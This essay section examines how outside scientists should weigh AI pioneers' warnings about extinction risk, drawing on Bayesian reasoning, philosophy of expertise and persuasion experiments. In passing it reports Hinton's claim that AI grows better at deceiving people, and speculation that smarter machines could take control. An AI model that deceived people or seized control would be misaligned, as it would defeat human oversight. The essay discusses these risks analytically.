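Two warnings are better evidence than one only if the second adds information. Suppose an outside scientist thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 49. She judges that a pioneer is three times as likely to warn of the danger if it is real as if it isn't, so each independent warning triples the odds. She judges that a pioneer is half as likely to dismiss the danger if it is real as if it isn't, so a dissent halves the odds.

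| What she has heard | Odds that the danger is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One warning | 3 to 49 | about 6% |
| Two independent warnings | 9 to 49 | about 16% |
| Two independent warnings and a dissent | 4.5 to 49 | about 8% |
| One warning, an echo of it and a dissent | 1.5 to 49 | about 3% |

In the last row, the second pioneer would have repeated the first one's warning whether or not it was true, so his agreement doesn't change the odds. The same three opinions lead the scientist to either 8 percent or 3 percent, depending on how the second pioneer reached his view.

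Goldman makes the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. In general, the second warning multiplies the odds by

P(second warns, given that the first has warned and the danger is real) / P(second warns, given that the first has warned and the danger is not real)

In the example, this ratio is 1 for a pure echo and 3 for an independent warning, and real cases may fall anywhere in between. If Bengio's ratio were 1.5, the scientist would end up at about 4 percent after hearing LeCun's dissent.

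In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to hesitate over the principle is that someone's choice of whom to follow can itself be evidence about the person followed. If Bengio had merely echoed Hinton, a listener would still have learned that a leading researcher who had known Hinton for many years trusted his judgement. That could make her trust Hinton somewhat more, so the 3 percent in the table may be slightly too low.

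### How independent Hinton and Bengio were

Hinton and Bengio were close allies long before 2023. LeCun recalls in his interview with Manyika that the three of them were working to revive interest in neural networks around 2010. Researchers with such a history tend to share assumptions and may share mistakes. But LeCun had the same history and came to the opposite conclusion. If the group had simply followed one leader, all three would have agreed. LeCun's dissent is evidence against the danger, but it also shows that members of this group can think for themselves, which makes Bengio's agreement with Hinton somewhat more informative.

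Hinton and Bengio also say they came to fear AI in different ways, Hinton through trying to build brain-like AI and Bengio through seeing GPT-4's unexpected progress in reasoning. Goldman would count this as evidence that they judged independently, because if Hinton had drawn the wrong lesson from his own research, Bengio would not have made that mistake.

Bengio signed the pause letter before Hinton spoke out, so he did not need Hinton's announcement to become concerned. But in early May his main concern was still misuse of chatbots, and he published his detailed case about rogue AI only later that month. Hinton could therefore have influenced him on extinction-level risk in particular, and the two old colleagues may well have discussed it in private. Goldman would still give Bengio's agreement some weight, because someone who examines another expert's reasons, looks for objections and answers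 them is not merely repeating that expert's view, and Bengio's essay does address several objections.

Hinton and Bengio also relied on some of the same evidence, since ChatGPT and its successors impressed both of them. If fluent language made these systems seem closer to human intelligence than they were, the two men could have reasoned separately and still made the same mistake. LeCun thinks many people in the industry are making roughly that mistake. A realistic ratio for Bengio's warning therefore lies between the ratios for an echo and an independent report. It is probably well above the ratio for an echo, because he had published reasons to expect the opposite of what he saw.

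### Whether anyone is better qualified

Sceptics can accept Hinton's expertise in neural networks and still deny that he has special insight into humanity's future. Building a technology takes different skills from predicting how people will use it, resist it or regulate it. The radiology forecast is one case where technical expertise did not produce a good prediction, and the research on transfer suggests that such failures are common. Aidan Gomez, who helped to invent the transformer, told O'Brien that the fear "relies on extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". As head of Cohere, he had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but by the usual standards he was also a builder of the technology, and a more recent one than Hinton.

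The usual argument for deferring to a pioneer is that nobody else is better qualified, and the LessWrong essay supports a version of it. The essay argues that nobody is an expert on the future of AI in the way that physicists were on what an atomic bomb could do or climatologists are on how fast the Earth will warm. It therefore recommends giving the three pioneers more weight than most other sources, but giving any single expert on AI risk less weight than an expert on most other problems. It says the friend who listened to Hinton "should not have updated so steeply", but finds his reaction understandable because experts of similar standing in other fields deserve more trust.

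In the example with odds, if a warning from an expert in a settled science were fifty times as likely if the danger was real than if it was not, it would raise the scientist's estimate of the danger from 2 percent to about 50 percent. Hinton's warning, which is only three times as likely if the danger is real, raises her estimate only to 6 percent. Someone who gives both warnings the same weight because they are used to experts in settled sciences will become far too confident.

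Other groups also have a claim to be consulted. Superforecasters have a proven record of prediction, and in the 2022 tournament they put the risk of extinction from AI far below the AI experts' estimate. But they earned that record on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody can build a record on human extinction. AI safety researchers have spent the most time on the question, but many chose the field because they were already worried. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to assign a subject to one group of experts, and he criticises Ballantyne for overlooking the benefits of letting outsiders in. The question draws on several kinds of expertise, so any group that claimed sole authority would leave out something relevant.

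Being the best-qualified people available wouldn't make the pioneers experts on extinction-level risk. By Goldman's definition, an expert must know a substantial amount about a subject in absolute terms, not just more than everyone else. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun easily meet that standard on how neural networks learn, but perhaps nobody meets it on whether machines smarter than people would take control.

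An outside scientist could therefore reasonably have deferred to Hinton and Bengio on the claim that AI was improving much faster than specialists had expected, which even some of their critics accepted. Their word could also justify a modest rise in her estimate of the risk of extinction. Ballantyne thinks it is acceptable for people to look into questions beyond their competence, even when they shouldn't hold confident opinions about them. A chemist who had ignored the subject would have been sensible to start reading about it because Hinton was frightened, or to ask a colleague in computer science why LeCun was not.

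## How long belief taken on authority lasts

A chemist who starts to worry about AI because Hinton is frightened will do little about it if the worry fades within a month. If Hinton changes his mind, she has no reasons of her own to keep worrying. For decades, psychologists have studied how belief taken on authority fades, though mostly with university students and campus issues. Hinton and Bengio have themselves changed their minds since 2023.

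### Weighing reasons and trusting a source

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo give an influential account of why some changes of mind last. They use "elaboration" to mean careful thought about the information that bears on an issue. How much of it people do depends on their motivation and ability. Someone who cares about a question and can follow it will test the arguments against what she knows and form an opinion from the result. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. Someone who lacks the interest or the knowledge takes the peripheral route and relies on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Many cases fall in between, because elaboration is a matter of degree.

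According to the model, opinions that people reach by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and hold up better against counterarguments. A person who has thought an argument through has usually connected it with other things she believes. If she agreed only because an expert said so, her opinion depends only on her trust in that expert.

Outside scientists may take both routes at once. They can care a great deal whether AI might end humanity, but Petty and Cacioppo point out that even highly motivated people may have to rely on a source's credibility when they can't judge the message. A physicist listening to Hinton could take his word on backpropagation but judge his argument that control helps with almost any goal for herself. If Petty and Cacioppo's model is right, her belief in the argument about control should last longer than her belief about backpropagation.

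*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports one of the founding experiments. In it, 145 students at the University of Missouri heard a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. Half heard that the change might come the following year, and half that it would come in ten years, long after they had left. Half believed that a local high school class had written the proposal, and half that it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. Some heard strong arguments, with statistics and data, and others weak ones, with quotations and personal opinions. The table gives their average agreement in standardised units. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

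| When the exam might start | Strong arguments, expert | Strong arguments, non-expert | Weak arguments, expert | Weak arguments, non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised agreement by about 1.1 units on average, and an expert source raised it by only about 0.1. Among students who would never take it, strong arguments added about 0.3 and the expert source about 0.7. But only the students who might have to take the exam and heard strong arguments agreed significantly more than students who had heard nothing, so the expert did not clearly persuade those who would never take it.

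Hinton's and Bengio's forecast of machines smarter than people within 5 to 20 years falls between these conditions. A scientist might treat it as distant, like the exam in ten years, and rely on a famous name. But unlike the students, she would probably still be around when such machines arrived.

### What remains after days or weeks

Petty and colleagues asked for opinions only straight after the recording, so their experiment can't show whether any of the changes lasted. Chaiken (1980) had already studied whether such changes last, in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. She analysed answers from 183 students at the University of Massachusetts, who read an interview with a university administrator. The administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six reasons why people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or why the university should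 adopt a trimester system. Half the students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it. About ten days later, an experimenter posing as a campus pollster phoned the students.

Students who did not expect to discuss the topic moved 2.59 points on a 15-point scale towards the likable administrator's view, but only 1.65 points of that change remained when they were phoned ten days later. Among students who did expect a discussion, the change was 2.48 points at first and 2.78 ten days later, which is no real difference. Reading more of the administrator's reasons also seems to have helped the change last. Among students who did not expect a discussion, those who read six reasons kept about 80 percent of their change, while those who read two kept about 35 percent. These groups had at most 26 people each, so the percentages are rough.

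Chaiken's experiment is an imperfect guide to deference. She varied how likable the administrator was, not how much he knew, although students also rated the likable version as more expert. The difference in initial opinions between involved and uninvolved students was statistically weak. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can act as a cue, because a reader can notice that there are six without thinking about any of them.

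*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) gives a firmer estimate by combining many such experiments from 1951 to 2003. People in these studies gave their opinion straight after a message and again an average of 18 days later. The table shows differences in agreement, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Straight after | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Credible source against a distrusted source | 0.45 | 0.24 |
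| Credible source against no message | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Message without a named source against no message | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Credible source against the message without a named source | 0.09 | 0.05 |

A lead of 0.45 means a randomly chosen person who heard the credible source had about a 62 percent chance of agreeing more than one who heard the distrusted source. After the delay, the chance was about 57 percent, so the credible source had lost almost half its advantage in under three weeks. But messages with no named source also lost about 40 percent of their effect. So persuasion generally fades, though some of the effect survived in every group that received a message.

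In the last row, naming a credible source added so little to the effect of an unattributed message that chance could explain the difference. Kumkale and Albarracín suggest that people assume a source is credible until they learn otherwise. If scientists do the same, Hinton's name would have mattered most to those who had already heard the arguments from people they distrusted.

Scientists outside AI might have become worried without Hinton. In the sleeper effect, a message from a distrusted source gains influence as people forget where it came from. A biologist who dismissed Bostrom's argument in 2014 because he was a philosopher might remember the argument years later but forget why she had dismissed it. But Kumkale and Albarracín found almost no such gain, only 0.02 standard deviations on average, when experimenters created the distrust by naming a non-credible source. They found a clear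 gain mainly when people had thought hard about a message before learning of a reason to doubt it.

People sometimes remember who made an argument better than the argument itself. In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) showed students campaign advertisements for an invented campus party. In one version, impressive candidates made poor proposals, such as installing cameras so that students could check the queue at the registrar's office from home. Students who then answered questions about the candidates, rather than the proposals, grew more favourable to the party over the next 45 minutes or so. The effect also appeared in an experiment with another topic and a two-week delay. Albarracín and colleagues think it occurred because students' memories of the source came to outweigh their memories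 of the arguments. News reports that open with the "Godfather of A.I." similarly direct attention to Hinton. A belief based on his authority could therefore last as long as people remember who he is, even if they remember his reasons poorly.

### Objections to the two routes

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that an expert's endorsement and an argument are both evidence, and that people reason from them in the same way rather than by two separate routes. Experimenters have usually described the source in a line or two and set out the arguments at length, which makes relying on the source look lazy. A scientist who studies Hinton's record as a forecaster, asks what he stood to gain and compares him with LeCun may be thinking harder than one who accepts a short argument about subgoals without examining it. If effort makes beliefs last, hers should last too. How long her belief lasts may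 then depend on how carefully she deferred to Hinton, rather than on whether she deferred at all.

The model also explains little about what makes an argument good. Petty and colleagues chose as "strong" the arguments that had made other students think favourable thoughts in a pretest, so it is unsurprising that these arguments persuaded the students who paid attention. The experiment can't show whether Hinton's arguments are strong in this sense, and AI Impacts' small polls suggest that they may not be for the public.

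Most of this research also took place in laboratories and classrooms, usually with university students who would often never hear the message again. The losses over 18 days show how quickly the effect of a single message fades, but scientists have now had more than three years of news about Hinton's warnings, and each report can revive a fading worry. YouGov's American polls fit a pattern of fading only loosely, since concern fell until late 2024 and then recovered.

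### When the authority moves

Reminders from an authority keep a belief stable only if the authority keeps saying the same thing. Hinton and Bengio have revised both their estimates and their proposed remedies since 2023.

| Date | Statement | What someone who simply followed the speaker would have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Hinton: it is "not inconceivable" that AI will wipe out humanity | Extinction is possible, with no probability attached |
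| July 2023 | Bengio: about a 20 percent chance of catastrophe | One chance in five |
| June 2024 | Hinton: more than 50 percent on his own judgement, 10 to 20 percent after allowing for other people's | Either figure, depending on which Hinton she follows |
| December 2024 | Hinton: 10 to 20 percent for extinction within thirty years | The lower figure, now with a deadline |
| August 2025 | Hinton: the same range, but maternal instincts in AI might keep people safe | The same risk, with a possible way out |
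| December 2025 | Hinton: probably more worried than when he left Google | A higher risk, by an unknown amount |
| January 2026 | Bengio: far more optimistic than a year before | A lower risk, by an unknown amount |

The two figures of June 2024 are the most awkward for a follower. Hinton gave them when he answered questions at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and he explained that he quoted the lower one because other people he knew were less worried. So Hinton was deferring as well. Suppose those people typically put the risk at 5 percent, as AI researchers did in 2023. To get from 50 percent down to 15, Hinton must have given their opinion a weight w for which

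(1 − w) × 50% + w × 5% = 15%

which makes w about 0.78. On that assumption, a scientist who adopts his public figure is relying mostly on people who disagree with him. If she then averages it with a survey of AI researchers, to be on the safe side, she counts the same opinions twice.

When Hinton spoke at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, his view of the remedy had changed more than his estimate of the risk. In 2023 he had told Rothman that nobody knew how to stop such systems from ever wanting control. Now he suggested that engineers try to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. A baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li disagreed at the same event, saying she wanted AI that preserves people's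 dignity and agency.

Someone who had only taken Hinton's word would have to add his new hope, that machines could have a caring instinct like a mother's, to the old fear without knowing whether the two fit together. Understanding his subgoal argument would let them examine the proposal. A caring instinct is also a goal, and engineers could specify it badly, like any other goal. A mother also overrules her child whenever she thinks it necessary. Machines that protected humanity in that way might prevent extinction but permanently take away people's control over the future, which the term "extinction-level risk" also covers.

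Bengio's optimism comes from his own research. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing what he calls Scientist AI. The system is meant to explain and predict but have no goals of its own, so that it can estimate whether another AI's planned action would cause harm and block the action if the danger is too high. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He knows the design better than almost anyone, but inventors often overrate their inventions. Even a good design won't protect people if companies choose to build something else.

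A few weeks earlier Hinton had told CNN that he was probably more worried than before, because AI had progressed even faster than he expected, especially at reasoning and at deceiving people. Anyone who had deferred to both men in 2023, when they broadly agreed, now had to follow one of them or settle on a view between theirs. A reader who knew their reasons could see that they could both be right, because Hinton was talking about how fast the danger was growing and Bengio about whether a remedy might exist.

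### From a name to the reasons

Even short-lived deference could matter a great deal if people use the time to study the question. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model allows for this, because in it the same feature of a message can act as a cue in one situation and affect how hard people think in another. A chemist might open Bengio's essay because of Hinton's name, but its arguments would then have to persuade her. If she never considers them, the effect of the name should fade roughly as it did for Chaiken's uninvolved students.

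A few people have described part of this path. The news about Hinton led Robert Wright to one of Hinton's old lectures, and Hofstadter's fear led Melanie Mitchell to re-examine her views. Bengio read more about AI safety after signing the pause letter and has since reorganised his research around the problem. He wasn't deferring to anyone, and as an AI researcher he could already read the technical literature, but his case shows that someone can sign a letter before doing most of the reading.

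A survey of people who work on AI safety could show how common the path is only if it recorded, with dates, what first drew them to the subject, what they read next and what finally made them change jobs. It would still miss everyone who became interested because of Hinton, read a little and returned to their own field. If 1,000 scientists started that way and 20 stayed, a survey of the 20 would make deference look like a reliable first step, although it had failed 98 percent of the time. Field's survey included some AI safety researchers, but his results don't show whose warning, if anyone's, had drawn them in.

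Another test is to compare what the outside scientists who signed the Statement on AI Risk published before and after May 2023. The clearest cases don't show that signing led to new research. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked for years on preventing engineered pandemics. In June 2023 he and several colleagues described a class in which students with no scientific training asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens. The paper came out about a week after the Statement, so Esvelt must have started the work before the list with Hinton's name on it was published. Max Tegmark, a physicist, had moved his research from cosmology to AI well before 2023. Alan Robock studies the effects of nuclear war on the climate, and the Statement named nuclear war as a global priority, so he could sign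 it without changing his work.

These three are too few and too well known to represent the at least 44 outside scientists on the list. A proper comparison would follow everyone in that group and match each with a similar scientist who did not sign. Even then, a physicist who took up AI after 2023 might have done so because the tools had become useful or because grants had become available.

### From persons to panels

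Governments have tried to create an authority that depends less on any one person. After a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to report every year without prescribing policy. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States.

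A panel's average opinion should move less than an individual's, but less so than the number of members suggests. If each member's estimate typically shifts by s points in a year, and the correlation between any two members' shifts is r, the average of n members typically shifts by

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With s at 10 points and r at 0.3, one expert moves by 10 points, a panel of 40 by about 5.6 and a panel of 100 by about 5.5. The extra sixty members barely steady the panel, because everybody reads the same papers and tries the same new systems. Adding members who think differently would steady it more than adding members who think alike. For the same reason, two panels provide less than twice as much evidence as one if the same people sit on both.

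A report's position can also stay steady because it says less. On the loss of human control, the 2025 report noted that some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. That would still be accurate if Hinton doubled his estimate. But it is little help to a scientist who wants to be told what to believe, because she has to choose among those opinions herself. Following Hinton would at least have given her a number, though perhaps one more exact than the evidence allows.

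A panel can persuade people by the peripheral route, just as a single person can. The expert source in Petty and colleagues' experiment was a commission chaired by a professor, and its expertise swayed students who had no stake in the exam. Many readers may likewise trust the International AI Safety Report because Bengio leads it, and if his reputation suffered, the report's might too. A panel's advantage is that it publishes its evidence chapter by chapter, with references. A chemist can check the pages on chemical weapons against what she knows, whereas an interview with Hinton gives her little in her own field to check.

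### Signing, advising and changing one's research

How much a scientist needs to understand depends on what she intends to do, and signing a statement requires the least. Signers of the Statement on AI Risk agree that extinction risk from AI deserves priority, and a scientist can reasonably sign because several qualified people think the risk is real. She should know what the statement claims and that other qualified people dispute it. She may believe it for only a few days, but her name stays on the list, so an old signature is poor evidence of what she thinks now.

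Advising a government is harder, because officials ask follow-up questions. A virologist who tells a ministry that chatbots could help someone make a pathogen can take a computer scientist's word for what the next model will be able to do, but she must understand for herself which laboratory steps are difficult and whether written instructions would make them easier. She also needs to know where AI experts disagree, so that she doesn't present one man's estimate as the view of the field. If Hinton's estimate changes between two meetings, she has to be able to explain why, because officials deciding how to spend public money will need to know more than that he changed his mind.

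Changing one's research demands the most of a scientist. Someone who spends several years on a problem has to choose which part of it to work on, recognise when an approach is failing and persuade reviewers who may think the whole subject absurd. A scientist who believes in the danger only because Hinton does cannot tell whether it is more useful to study how networks represent goals, how people supervise systems smarter than themselves or how a pandemic would spread. Even Bengio, who had long accepted Russell's argument, changed his research only after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for himself. A scientist in another field can still rely on others for much of the knowledge she needs. Esvelt, for example, could study the answers his students got from language models and leave the workings of the models to others. But she has to understand for herself how her own subject bears on the danger.
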